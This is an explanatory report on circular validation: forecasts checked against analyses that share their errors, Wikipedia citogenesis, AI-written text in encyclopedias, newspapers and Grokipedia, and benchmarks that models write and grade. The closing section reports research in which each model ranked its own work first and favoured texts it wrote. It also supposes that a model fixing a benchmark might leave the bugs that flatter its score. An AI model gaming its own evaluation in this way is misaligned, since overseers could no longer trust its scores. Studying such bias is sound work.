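Weather forecasters face the same difficulty when they check a global forecast. They need to know the temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a grid, including over oceans, where there are few instruments. They usually fill the gaps with an analysis, which is an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given time. Forecasting centres produce an analysis by combining observations with a short forecast from their own model (Hu, Dance and colleagues, 2023, *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations*). The next forecast then starts from that analysis.

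Suppose the short forecast for a town is 12 degrees, and an accurate thermometer there reads 10. If the centre gives the thermometer 60% of the weight, the analysis is 10.8 degrees. The forecast was wrong by 2 degrees, but a comparison with the analysis shows an error of only 1.2. At a place with no useful observations, the analysis equals the short forecast, so the comparison shows no error even if the forecast is wrong.

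A forecast made several days earlier may come from the same model as the analysis, even though it does not enter the analysis directly in this way. If that model tends to make a region too warm, both the old forecast and the new analysis will probably be too warm there. Errors unrelated to the analysis build up as the forecast extends further ahead, so the shared error should matter less. Hu and colleagues note that the correlation with the analysis is particularly strong for short forecasts.

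The scores of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fit this pattern. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points that together give a range of possible outcomes. The score measures the distance between the predicted range and the recorded value, so lower is better. For temperature near the ground one day ahead, the ensemble scored 0.41 degrees against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is a common reference for researchers, and 0.30 against the centre's operational analysis. Changing the record reduced the apparent error by 27%. At five days, the scores were 0.61 and 0.55, a reduction of only 10%.

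Some of this reduction is legitimate. ERA5 has its own errors and comes from an older version of the ECMWF model, so it may make a good forecast look worse than it is. Comparing the two scores shows how much the choice of record matters, but not which score is closer to the truth.

### Why a blurred record makes forecasts look better

Machine learning has added another problem. Gupta and colleagues at NVIDIA worked with American government and nonprofit researchers to develop HealDA, a neural network that produces an analysis from 24 hours of observations, without a short forecast as input. They trained it to reproduce ERA5, then used its analyses as starting points for existing, unmodified AI forecasting models. These forecasts lost less than a day of lead time compared with forecasts started from ERA5, so a four-day forecast from HealDA was at least about as accurate as a five-day forecast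 from ERA5.

Gupta and colleagues then tested how much the choice of record affects the scores. They used three sets of forecasts for 2022: the ECMWF ensemble, an AI model called FourCastNet3 starting from ERA5, and the same AI model starting from HealDA. They scored each set against ERA5 and then against HealDA's analysis. For humidity about three kilometres up, the first two did about equally well against ERA5, and the third was roughly 18 hours behind. Against HealDA's analysis, the same forecasts all scored much better, by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time.

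The reason is that HealDA's humidity estimates are smoother than ERA5's. When a network trained to minimise its average error cannot locate a patch of moist air exactly, it reduces that error by spreading the moisture over the area where the patch might be. If a forecast places a sharp patch slightly too far east, it is penalised twice against a sharp record, once for the moisture in the wrong place and once for the moisture missing from the right one. Both penalties are smaller against a blurred record. Gupta and colleagues give an extreme case in which the forecast and the record both consist of the long-term average for the season. The score is then perfect, but the forecast contains no information about the day's weather.

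Scoring against HealDA's version of a variable does not always improve the results. The height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large weather systems, has little fine detail to blur. HealDA's version of it was slightly too noisy, and scoring against it left the results unchanged or a little worse.

A blurred record does little harm to a comparison between forecasts if it helps them all equally, but it can distort the comparison when each system has its own record. Scoring forecasts against one's own analysis is an accepted international practice for physics-based models, but it favors an AI system whose analysis is smoother than its rivals'. When Gupta and colleagues scored each set of forecasts this way, the HealDA-based forecasts of temperature and humidity in parts of the upper atmosphere appeared up to about 20% better than the ERA5-based ones. When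 they scored both sets against ERA5, the HealDA-based forecasts were worse for most variables.

A shift of 12 to 24 hours is large in this field. Gupta and colleagues equate 24 hours with a decade of traditional model development, and differences of about this size decide some published comparisons between AI systems. Huracan's developers reported that it, another AI system, equalled or beat the ECMWF ensemble in most cases, but they scored each system against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues argue that such a comparison can't establish which system is better.

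They recommend scoring all systems against the same record, made without machine learning, such as ERA5, a conventional analysis or direct observations. This removes the advantage of choosing a smooth target, but the shared record may still favor some systems. In their results, the ERA5-based forecasts had their largest lead at the shortest range, where they were compared with the same analysis they had started from.

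AI models that learned from ERA5 may have a similar advantage over physics-based models. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) checked this by repeating part of their comparison using ECMWF's operational analyses instead of ERA5. The results were broadly consistent, so it is less likely that the AI models did well only because they had learned ERA5's peculiarities. But Biegert and colleagues caution that both records only approximate the real atmosphere. Because the two also share much of their input data and have similar components, the difference between them probably understates the error in ERA5, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

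### Measuring the bias from outside

Researchers can measure how much a record favours a source by scoring the same answers against that record and against an outside measurement. Gupta and colleagues did part of this for HealDA. They started six-hour forecasts from HealDA and from ERA5, then compared both sets with direct measurements taken after the forecasts began, which neither analysis had used. The HealDA forecasts had slightly larger errors for every variable tested, and the difference was greatest for winds high in the atmosphere. ERA5's advantage therefore did not come only from its use as the record for scoring.

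Rogers and Janiga (2025), in *Skill of long-range forecasts of ocean wave spectra from the Navy ESPC*, made the comparison more directly. They scored 25 forecasts of wave heights from a US Navy model twice, once against the model's own analyses and once against measurements from a French-Chinese satellite. The forecasts started two weeks apart and extended 45 days ahead. The two sets of scores largely agreed, and Rogers and Janiga conclude that the model's own analysis is a reliable record for this purpose. But the forecasts consistently correlated better with the model's own analysis than with the satellite measurements, as one would expect if the forecasts and the analysis share errors.

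This result does not contradict the HealDA study. Rogers and Janiga compared forecasts at least a day old, many of them a week or more old, with analyses from the same physics-based system. By then, the errors built up in the forecasts were probably much larger than those they shared with the analyses. They also did not rank systems that each had a different record. Even so, they warn that comparing a model with its own analysis cannot reveal faults in the model's physics or calibration, since the same faults can appear in both.

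The satellite was not a completely independent check either. Its readings needed correcting against a trusted buoy in the North Pacific, but it passed close to the buoy too rarely for a direct comparison, so Rogers and Janiga used a wave model as a go-between. They compared the model with the buoy and with satellite readings taken within 700 kilometres of the buoy, then adjusted the readings until the two relationships matched. The model drops out of the final formula, but the method works only if the model's errors at the buoy are typical of the surrounding area. The adjustment was small, yet it reversed the direction of the model's apparent bias in most of their worldwide comparisons, so a forecaster who used the raw readings might have adjusted the model in the wrong direction.

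A model's own analysis is appealing because it covers everything. It gave Rogers and Janiga about 15 million comparisons for each forecast range, whereas the satellite gave about 11,500 at the start of the forecasts. But to measure how much the analysis favours the model, researchers need to score the same forecasts against both the analysis and the satellite data. The two dental studies could not isolate this effect because they used different patients. For tongue diagnosis, it isn't clear what the outside measurement would be, since a brain scan can confirm a stroke but can't show which traditional syndrome the patient has.

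## Encyclopedias, newspapers and search answers that absorb the source's text

Medical papers and forecasting centres usually document how they built their records, so a careful reader can find out whether those records drew on the test or forecast being checked. Encyclopedias and newspapers seldom provide such documentation. Writers reword claims they take from one another, and after two or three rewordings readers can't tell from the page where a claim began.

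### How an invented claim gets a footnote

The cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word "citogenesis" for this process in a November 2011 strip of his web comic *xkcd*. Someone adds an unsourced claim to a Wikipedia article. A hurried journalist then looks up the subject and repeats the claim without mentioning Wikipedia. Later, an editor looking for support for the claim cites the journalist's article in the Wikipedia entry. Other writers can then repeat the claim, which now has a source that appears reliable.

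On 8 February 2009, shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added a false "Wilhelm" to his many first names on German Wikipedia. The tabloid *Bild* printed the altered list, and other outlets, including *Spiegel Online*, repeated the name. When Wikipedia's editors asked for evidence, someone cited *Spiegel Online*. The hoaxer explained the hoax on the media-criticism site BILDblog on 10 February.

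Another case developed over several years. Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, had seen coatis, which are relatives of the raccoon, on a trip to Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks. In July 2008, as a joke, Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. British newspapers picked up the name, and Wikipedia's article eventually cited a 2010 piece in the *Telegraph* for it. By the time *The New Yorker* told the story in May 2014, some people did call coatis Brazilian aardvarks. The claim had become partly true, much like a self-fulfilling prediction, whereas Guttenberg never acquired the name Wilhelm.

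Citogenesis is a form of circular reporting. It becomes circular validation when someone judges Wikipedia by how well it agrees with the press. Wikipedia is the source and the newspapers are the record, so an error that newspapers copied from Wikipedia, such as "Wilhelm", counts as correct. An auditor can catch some of these cases by comparing dates, because Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles. A claim is suspect if it appeared in the article before the newspaper printed it, although editors also add true claims first and look for sources afterwards.

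Nobody knows how common citogenesis is. Both of these hoaxes were discovered because the person responsible admitted it, and a hoax whose author never confessed may still be in place, with a citation to a reputable source. The list of known cases has the same gap as the biopsy records of men screened for prostate cancer, which include few of the cancers that screening missed.

### Experiments on Wikipedia's influence

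Two randomised experiments measured how much Wikipedia shapes what experts write, without relying on the experts to admit using it. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley commissioned articles on advanced chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, published a randomly chosen half and withheld the rest. They then checked whether the wording of later papers in chemistry journals had moved closer to the published articles than to the withheld ones.

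The wording of related journal articles moved closer to that of the new Wikipedia articles. The first version of the study estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one in 300 words in those journal articles, and a later revision lowered the figure to about one in 830. Either figure is a small share of any single paper, but the experiment involved only a handful of new Wikipedia articles, and the journal literature was written by specialists. The benefit went disproportionately to researchers without traditional access to scientific information, who would also have had the fewest other sources for checking what they read.

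Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022) used the same design for law in *Trial by Internet*. Law students wrote more than 150 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers again published a random half. Having an article increased a case's citations in later judgments by more than 20%. The increase was greatest when the case supported the citing judge's argument. It came mainly from the High Court, whose judges have heavier caseloads than those of the appeal courts, so Wikipedia may have served as a shortcut for busy judges or the lawyers appearing before them.

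Neither experiment involved false claims, so neither measures how often an error would spread. They also don't show whether the influence was harmful, since a good summary may simply have led people to relevant work. But journal articles and court judgments look like ideal independent checks on an encyclopedia, and in these experiments Wikipedia had partly shaped both. Someone who counted citations to check whether Wikipedia had chosen the important Irish cases would be giving it credit for citations it had caused.

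### AI-written text in Wikipedia

With chatbots, this copying no longer has to start with a hoax. An editor can ask ChatGPT for a paragraph and paste it into an article. A reader who later checks ChatGPT against that article is comparing the model with its own output. The same happens when a reader checks Grok against Grokipedia, except that the ChatGPT text appears under a human editor's name.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gave the first broad estimate of how much AI-generated text Wikipedia contained. It used two detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, each set to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles and smaller shares of German, French and Italian ones. If the error rate stayed at 1%, up to a fifth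 of the flagged English articles were false alarms. Brooks and colleagues still regard the 5% figure as a lower bound, because detectors also miss AI text. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality and were often self-promotional or one-sided.

That estimate is now out of date, and later figures cover only parts of Wikipedia or measure something different. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the effect of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. On Korean Wikipedia, where a tool labels the edits made with it, 11.1% of new articles over ten months from spring 2025 were AI-assisted.

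More recent estimates cover the web as a whole, but they vary with what the researchers counted. According to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*, the Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages sampled in July 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports a figure of 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which corrects for detector errors and sample make-up, estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI text in August 2026. The gap between Pew's two figures is useful to a checker because a page written before the end of 2022 is very unlikely to contain a chatbot's answer.

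The closest look at how AI text affects an encyclopedia comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and other newcomers to write for Wikipedia. It accounts for about 19% of the new active editors on the English edition. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how staff used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check all 3,078 articles created through Wiki Education's programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, about 6%, none of them created before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles and checking their citations.

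Only 7% of the flagged articles cited works that don't exist, which was fewer than expected. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that the cited source was real and looked relevant but did not contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. A claim that fails verification may still be true, but its footnote doesn't support it. A reader who only glances at the footnote will think that it does.

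An invented reference is easier to catch than a failed verification, in which the cited source exists but doesn't support the claim. Anyone who searches for an invented reference will find nothing, while a failed verification is only caught by reading the source. Wiki Education found that most of the edits it later reverted had seemed acceptable on a quick review. If a chatbot wrote the sentence and chose the footnote, the claim appears to have two origins but has only one, as with the Grokipedia article that cited a conversation with Grok.

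Wiki Education checked only the articles that Pangram had flagged. Students also misread sources when they don't use AI, so measuring how much of the failure rate is due to chatbots would require a comparable set of unflagged articles. The rate was more than two-thirds, which is probably too high for ordinary carelessness to explain most of it.

### AI-written text in newspapers

Wikipedia's editors rely heavily on newspapers, so AI text in the press can reach the encyclopedia even if no editor uses a chatbot. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed human and AI writing.

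The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 27.7% for weather reports, many of which follow a template, and 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces, many of them by guest contributors, compared with 0.7% of news articles.

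Local papers matter more to an encyclopedia than their size suggests because they are often the only press that covers a small town's mayor or a minor company. An editor who wants to confirm a detail may have nowhere else to look. Copied text can therefore make up a large share of the coverage of such subjects even if it is a small share of the press as a whole.

Readers can seldom tell whether a newspaper article contains AI-generated text. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Twelve of the newspapers had public policies allowing AI use with conditions, two banned it, and the rest had no public policy. Some reporters may also not know that they are publishing AI-generated text. The detector Pangram classified one article as human-written but marked a quotation in it as AI-generated. The person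 quoted had probably sent the reporter the quotation in that form.

The researchers also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand for invented or incorrect details, such as fabricated quotes and wrong dates. They found at least one in 41% of the AI-generated articles and in 5% of the human-written ones. The samples are small, but if these rates held across the whole collection, about 2.1% of all articles would be AI-generated and contain such an error, and about 4.5% would be human-written and contain one. Leaving aside the mixed articles, AI-generated articles would make up about one in twenty of the total but about a third of those with errors.

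When a chatbot is checked against a news article, an error in the article will raise the chatbot's score if it came from the chatbot, but will usually lower the score if it was the reporter's misprint.

Nobody has yet measured how many Wikipedia footnotes cite AI-written news. The newspaper audit shows that such articles are available for Wikipedia editors to cite and are usually not labeled as AI-written.

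### How far to trust the detectors

Most of these estimates depend on detectors, usually one company's. False alarms are the easier error to measure, because researchers can test a detector on text from before ChatGPT, when nearly everything was human-written. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from that period, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, too few to explain the roughly 17,000 it did flag. Two of the study's co-authors created Pangram, but a separate test by Jabarian and Imas, which the study cites, found a similarly low rate of 0.08%.

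AI text that detectors miss is harder to measure, because researchers would need to know which published articles a machine had written. Wiki Education acknowledges in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a follow-up to the audit, that it has no good way to assess how much Pangram misses. Research cited in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) found that detectors do worse on paraphrased or translated text and on kinds of writing they were not built for. When Russell and colleagues translated 300 newspaper articles into 12 languages, the AI scores fell by 13% on average.

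Detectors often disagree about individual texts. In the newspaper study, a rival program, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98% of the articles that Pangram labeled human-written, but on only 78% of those it labeled AI-generated. Pew found that Pangram's free and commercial versions agreed on 96% of pages, but most web pages are human-written, so two detectors that usually label pages human-written would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.61. Detectors are therefore much better at tracking the share of AI text in a large collection than at classifying a particular page.

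Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not measure the copied share. It could show that a machine wrote the text, but not whether ChatGPT would give the same answer. An article drafted with another company's model might contradict ChatGPT. Conversely, an editor might look up a date with ChatGPT and then write the sentence without help. The detector would classify that sentence as human-written, even though the date came from ChatGPT.

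### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is easier to study because its authorship is plain. According to Musk, Grok started from Wikipedia's million most popular articles. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), an analysis for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subject. Their similarity in meaning averaged 0.79, against about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. Because of this copying, Grokipedia's agreement with Wikipedia does little to confirm that Wikipedia is right. If Wikipedia has a date wrong and Grok kept it, the two encyclopedias agree because Grok copied the mistake.

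Where the two encyclopedias differ, several reviewers have found Grokipedia weaker. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact judged Grokipedia's departures from Wikipedia to be error-prone and poorly sourced. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* counted 2.6 million citations to websites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. These made up 6% of Grokipedia's citations, twice the share in English Wikipedia.

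Comparing those two shares is itself slightly circular. Wikipedia's editors drew up the list and enforce it in their own articles, so Wikipedia was bound to do well. An encyclopedia with different but equally sound judgement would score worse. But this objection is weak for the worst examples, since few people would defend citing the white nationalist forum Stormfront, which Indicator found in Grokipedia 42 times.

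Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found a second Grokipedia article that merged him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. It described a career in minor league baseball that led to a Pulitzer Prize. But Adair also found that Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because Grok is good at finding obscure details on the web and its articles can supply context and balance that Wikipedia's lack. His own Wikipedia biography has no errors in its 700 words, but it dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and includes no criticism. The Grokipedia article with 32 errors is eight times as long and has an error about every 175 words.

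Only seven of those 32 errors were outright inventions. The others could be just as misleading to someone checking Grok, because a mistake with a real origin can come with a footnote to a real source. *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, by DiResta, gives an example from another biography. Grokipedia claimed that DiResta's research team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. Grok had repeated a false allegation that was already circulating, so a reader who searched for confirmation would have found some.

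An encyclopedia can recover from such errors if readers can correct them. In its first months, Grokipedia's review system decided on the typical suggestion in about three minutes, but it stopped around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson discovered this when they saw suggestions that had been waiting for over six weeks. To rule out that Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted a simple, well-documented fact, that SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June, and got no response.

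They then examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found 13,002 suggestions waiting and no decisions from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the article text. Poor suggestions are very unlikely to explain the halt, because the system had been accepting 76.5% of factual corrections until then. The updates resumed in late September 2026, according to Adair.

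A frozen record preserves Grok's old mistakes, so Grok's answers still match it when they repeat those mistakes. If Grok now gives the correct answer, that answer contradicts the record and counts as an error. In both cases, the comparison fails to measure Grok's accuracy.

Grokipedia's log of changes is also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, although in several cases the article still contained the change. Researchers could no longer rely on the log to tell how much of an article came from readers rather than from Grok. On Wikipedia, they could compare every version of the text.

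Far fewer people read Grokipedia than Wikipedia, but other companies' chatbots cite it. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes Glen Allsopp of Ahrefs, who told The Verge about a test of 13.6 million prompts. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 responses (about 2%) and the English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (about 21%). Law's March 2026 count, which covers several AI products, was 356,200 citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's lead was therefore 70 to 1 in chatbot citations, compared with more than 1,600 to 1 in visits from search engines, so Grokipedia is much closer to Wikipedia in citations than in search visits. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a ranking that Ahrefs updates, still places Wikipedia second, behind Reddit.

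AI tools appear to use Grokipedia mostly for obscure or highly specific factual questions, a pattern the averages don't show. Jim Yu of the analytics firm BrightEdge told The Verge that Google's AI Overviews usually cite it alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first. If a reader asks Grok about a little-known battle and then asks ChatGPT, which answers from Grokipedia, both answers come from Grok, and there may be no other source to check them against.

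### Search answers that cite earlier answers

Early chatbots answered only from what they had learned in training. Many now search the web first, read some of the pages they find, and write an answer with links to them. This makes answers more current and lets readers check whether the model summarised a page faithfully. But a faithful summary repeats the page's errors, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the claim is true. To test the claim itself, the reader needs a page that the model didn't use, by an author who didn't rely on the model.

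Such pages may be getting harder to find. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the marketing firm Graphite's estimate that AI wrote most of the text in about half of new English-language articles online. The share rose to 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release but has hardly changed since early 2025.

In June 2026 Graphite published a simulation of what might happen if search tools relied on AI-generated articles, as described in Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*. Its researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions such as "What is the best restaurant in San Francisco?" They first gave the models real web pages that commercial AI search tools had found. They then turned the models' answers into articles and used those as the reference pages for later rounds. Over the rounds, the models became increasingly likely to recommend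 the same things.

The simulation demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't establish that commercial search tools behave this way. The researchers chose which pages to give the models, whereas a real search engine would rank those pages against the rest of the web and might filter some out. OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that they continually improve their systems. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on how to appear in AI search results.

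Answers that converge aren't necessarily wrong. Everyone should get the same answer about who won a football match, and the question of which restaurant is best has no correct answer. But readers can misinterpret agreement when they use it to judge a source's track record. If ten web pages recommend the same restaurant as a chatbot, a reader may conclude that the chatbot has good taste, when the pages copied its recommendation from last month.

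Businesses can start such a loop on purpose. Axios reports that companies rank their own products first on their websites, hoping that chatbots will cite the rankings, and that some pay people to recommend the products on Reddit. A customer may take a chatbot's recommendation for a neutral opinion, then find apparent confirmation on the pages that the company planted.

### Translated Wikipedias

Machine text can make up most of a Wikipedia in a language with few speakers. Greenlandic has about 57,000 speakers. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned the language, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021, people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles, many of them using machine translators. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that one article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted almost everything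 and eventually asked Wikipedia's language committee to close the edition. The committee agreed in September 2025, noting that AI tools had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

The problem extends beyond Greenlandic. Volunteers on Wikipedias in four African languages told Judah they estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

In these cases the record is misleading about the language as well as the facts. Suppose a developer tests whether a translation program writes good Greenlandic by comparing its output with Greenlandic Wikipedia. If that program or a similar one produced the articles, its characteristic mistakes will look like normal usage, and a fluent speaker's correct sentence might score worse than the program's. The usual safeguard is to ask a native speaker, but that is harder when a language has few speakers and even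 fewer who edit Wikipedia. Developers also train translation programs on Wikipedia text, so the mistakes can return in the next version.

Korean Wikipedia shows how a larger community can handle the same technology. A Korean editor built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English Wikipedia articles and asks the editor to review the result before publishing it. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that only 55 people used it in its first ten months, most of them experienced editors. Their work accounted for 27.0% of all the text added to the encyclopedia in that time. The articles were longer than others and attracted more readers.

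The tool tags every edit, so a researcher can count the AI-assisted articles exactly and follow them over time without a detector. But new articles began to arrive faster than the community could review them, so the editors organised extra reviewing and eventually limited the tool's use.

Song and colleagues also found that the translations carried over the English editors' decisions about what to include and how to present it. A translation may be entirely accurate, but its agreement with the English article shows only that it was translated well. Agreement would support the English article's claims if Korean editors had written their own article from Korean sources.

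### Wikipedia's rules and the case for human checking

Wikipedia has long had a rule against citogenesis. Editors may not cite Wikipedia in any language, websites that copy it, or publications that took the claim from it. The rule works well against obvious copies such as mirror sites. It works much less well against a newspaper that used Wikipedia without mentioning it, because editors can't exclude an article for relying on Wikipedia if they don't know that it did. In the Guttenberg case, *Spiegel Online* looked like the kind of source editors are supposed to cite.

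The English Wikipedia has added rules about AI in stages. In August 2025 it made it easier for administrators to delete AI-generated articles quickly, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. In November, a short guideline told editors not to use language models to create new articles from scratch. The current guideline, which 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates to 20 March 2026, is much broader. It prohibits using a language model to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions for polishing their own prose, provided that the model adds no content of its own, and they may use a model to translate an article from another language. For translations, according to heise online, the editor must know the foreign language well enough to confirm the translation and must check the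 original article's sources.

These rules cover one language edition, and they depend on editors recognising AI text or admitting they used it. They also don't cover AI text that arrives through a newspaper, because an editor who carefully summarises an AI-written local news story in their own words has followed every rule about AI.

Defenders of AI assistance reply that a text should be judged by its accuracy, which people can check, rather than by its origin. Wiki Education's practice partly supports them. Staff remove student text that Pangram flags in a live article, but the student can restore it by quoting a supporting passage from the cited source for each claim. The organisation also recommends chatbots for finding sources and spotting gaps in articles. In a small survey of classes that tried this, 87% of the responses from students who had used AI rated it helpful. DiResta and Robertson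 think an AI-written encyclopedia could cover more people and events, and in more depth, if humans stayed involved.

The reply is right when someone has compared each claim with a source independent of the chatbot, because that check usually catches wrong claims and keeps right ones. Such selective copying does little damage to a comparison, even if the entry repeats the chatbot's words.

A person's name on the article doesn't guarantee that anyone checked it in this way, though. The people who labelled texts while seeing GPT-4's suggestions were also reviewers, and they accepted most of the suggestions. Many of the students whose articles failed verification had presumably read the fluent text before publishing it. Wiki Education reports that many instructors who tried to confirm claims in flagged work concluded that chatbots could not yet write verifiable text for Wikipedia. That was in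 2025, and newer models may do better.

Proper checking also takes a long time. Wiki Education estimates that its staff would need far more time to verify an AI-generated article than to research and write one. A student can generate an article in minutes, so AI-generated text will tend to accumulate faster than people check it, as it did even among Korean Wikipedia's experienced editors.

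## Benchmarks that a model writes, grades or repairs

New models soon score close to the maximum on existing benchmarks, and harder benchmarks are slow and expensive to write by hand. Developers have therefore begun to give much of this work to language models. A model can now write the questions, judge the answers and maintain the software for its own test.

Writing, grading and repairing a benchmark can each raise a model's score in a different way, even without any intention to cheat. A model that writes the questions may write ones that suit it, and if it also writes the answer key, its mistakes are marked as correct. A model that grades may pass wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes. A model that repairs the benchmark's software may fix the bugs that lower its score but leave those that raise it.

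### Three models that each came first

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of having a model write the texts for a translation test and judge the translations. They used three models that did well in a 2025 translation competition: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored the translations from 1 to 6.

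Xu and colleagues converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. Ties were common, so most of the averages were well below 2.

| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others.

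Self-bias is the advantage a model gains from a benchmark it wrote or graded. Xu and colleagues calculate it as the model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on its peers' tests. For Claude, this is 1.123 minus the average of 1.564 and 1.782, or −0.550. A negative number means the model ranks better on its own test than on its peers' tests.

They then repeated the experiment with each model doing only one of the two jobs. When the models only wrote the texts, a separate program, MetricX-QE, estimated the quality of the translations. When the models only judged, the texts came from FLORES-200, a collection written by people.

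| Job | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models had significantly more self-bias when they both wrote the texts and did the judging than when they only wrote the texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But for Gemini and GPT, judging alone produced more self-bias than doing both, so the two biases don't simply add together. Xu and colleagues caution that the judging figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the texts were different.

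The measure also has a weakness because it treats the peers' view as a stand-in for true quality. Suppose three models are equally good and never tie. Two of them always rank themselves first, while the third is perfectly fair. The fair model gives itself an average rank of 2, but its peers give it 2.5 because each puts itself first. Its measured self-bias is −0.5, although it has none. Some of each figure in the table may therefore come from the other two models' bias. The three first places that the models gave themselves are stronger evidence of self-bias, since at most one model can be the best translator of such texts.

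### Why a model does well on its own questions

Xu and colleagues found two reasons why writing the texts helps a model, even when another program does the scoring. One is that a model avoids texts it can't translate well. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation together with each text. When the models wrote only the text, their own translations became worse, and Gemini's error score for Bemba rose from 2.73 to 8.49.

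Removing the reference translation did not remove the self-bias. With both jobs and no reference translation, the self-bias was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude in Bemba. Xu and colleagues attribute what remained to each model's writing habits, which that model handles better than its rivals do. Although the instructions varied the topic, length and style, a model's texts on different topics resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts.

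Some of these habits are malfunctions. About 22% of Gemini's texts, and 6% of GPT's, got stuck repeating the same words. One of Gemini's texts in Aymara, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times where a list of activities should be. Gemini's translation skips the repetition and ends with "various other activities". Gemini cleaned up its own broken texts slightly more often than the other two models did. This can't explain Claude's self-bias, because none of Claude's texts got stuck repeating words. Claude's bias was small when it only wrote the texts and the largest of the three when it also judged, so most of it probably came from judging.

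Choosing more varied texts reduced self-bias. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most similar to the rest with the 50 least similar. With MetricX-QE scoring, self-bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to roughly zero for Claude. When the models also judged, the improvement was smaller for Claude and not significant for GPT.

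Self-bias also depends on the language. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, it stayed within 0.15 of zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that models write more varied text in languages they know well, which leaves fewer habits for the writer to exploit. On open-ended chatbot questions, they report that self-bias was close to zero in English and Korean but much larger in Bemba and Aymara. This was true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's self-bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so fluency doesn't always remove it.

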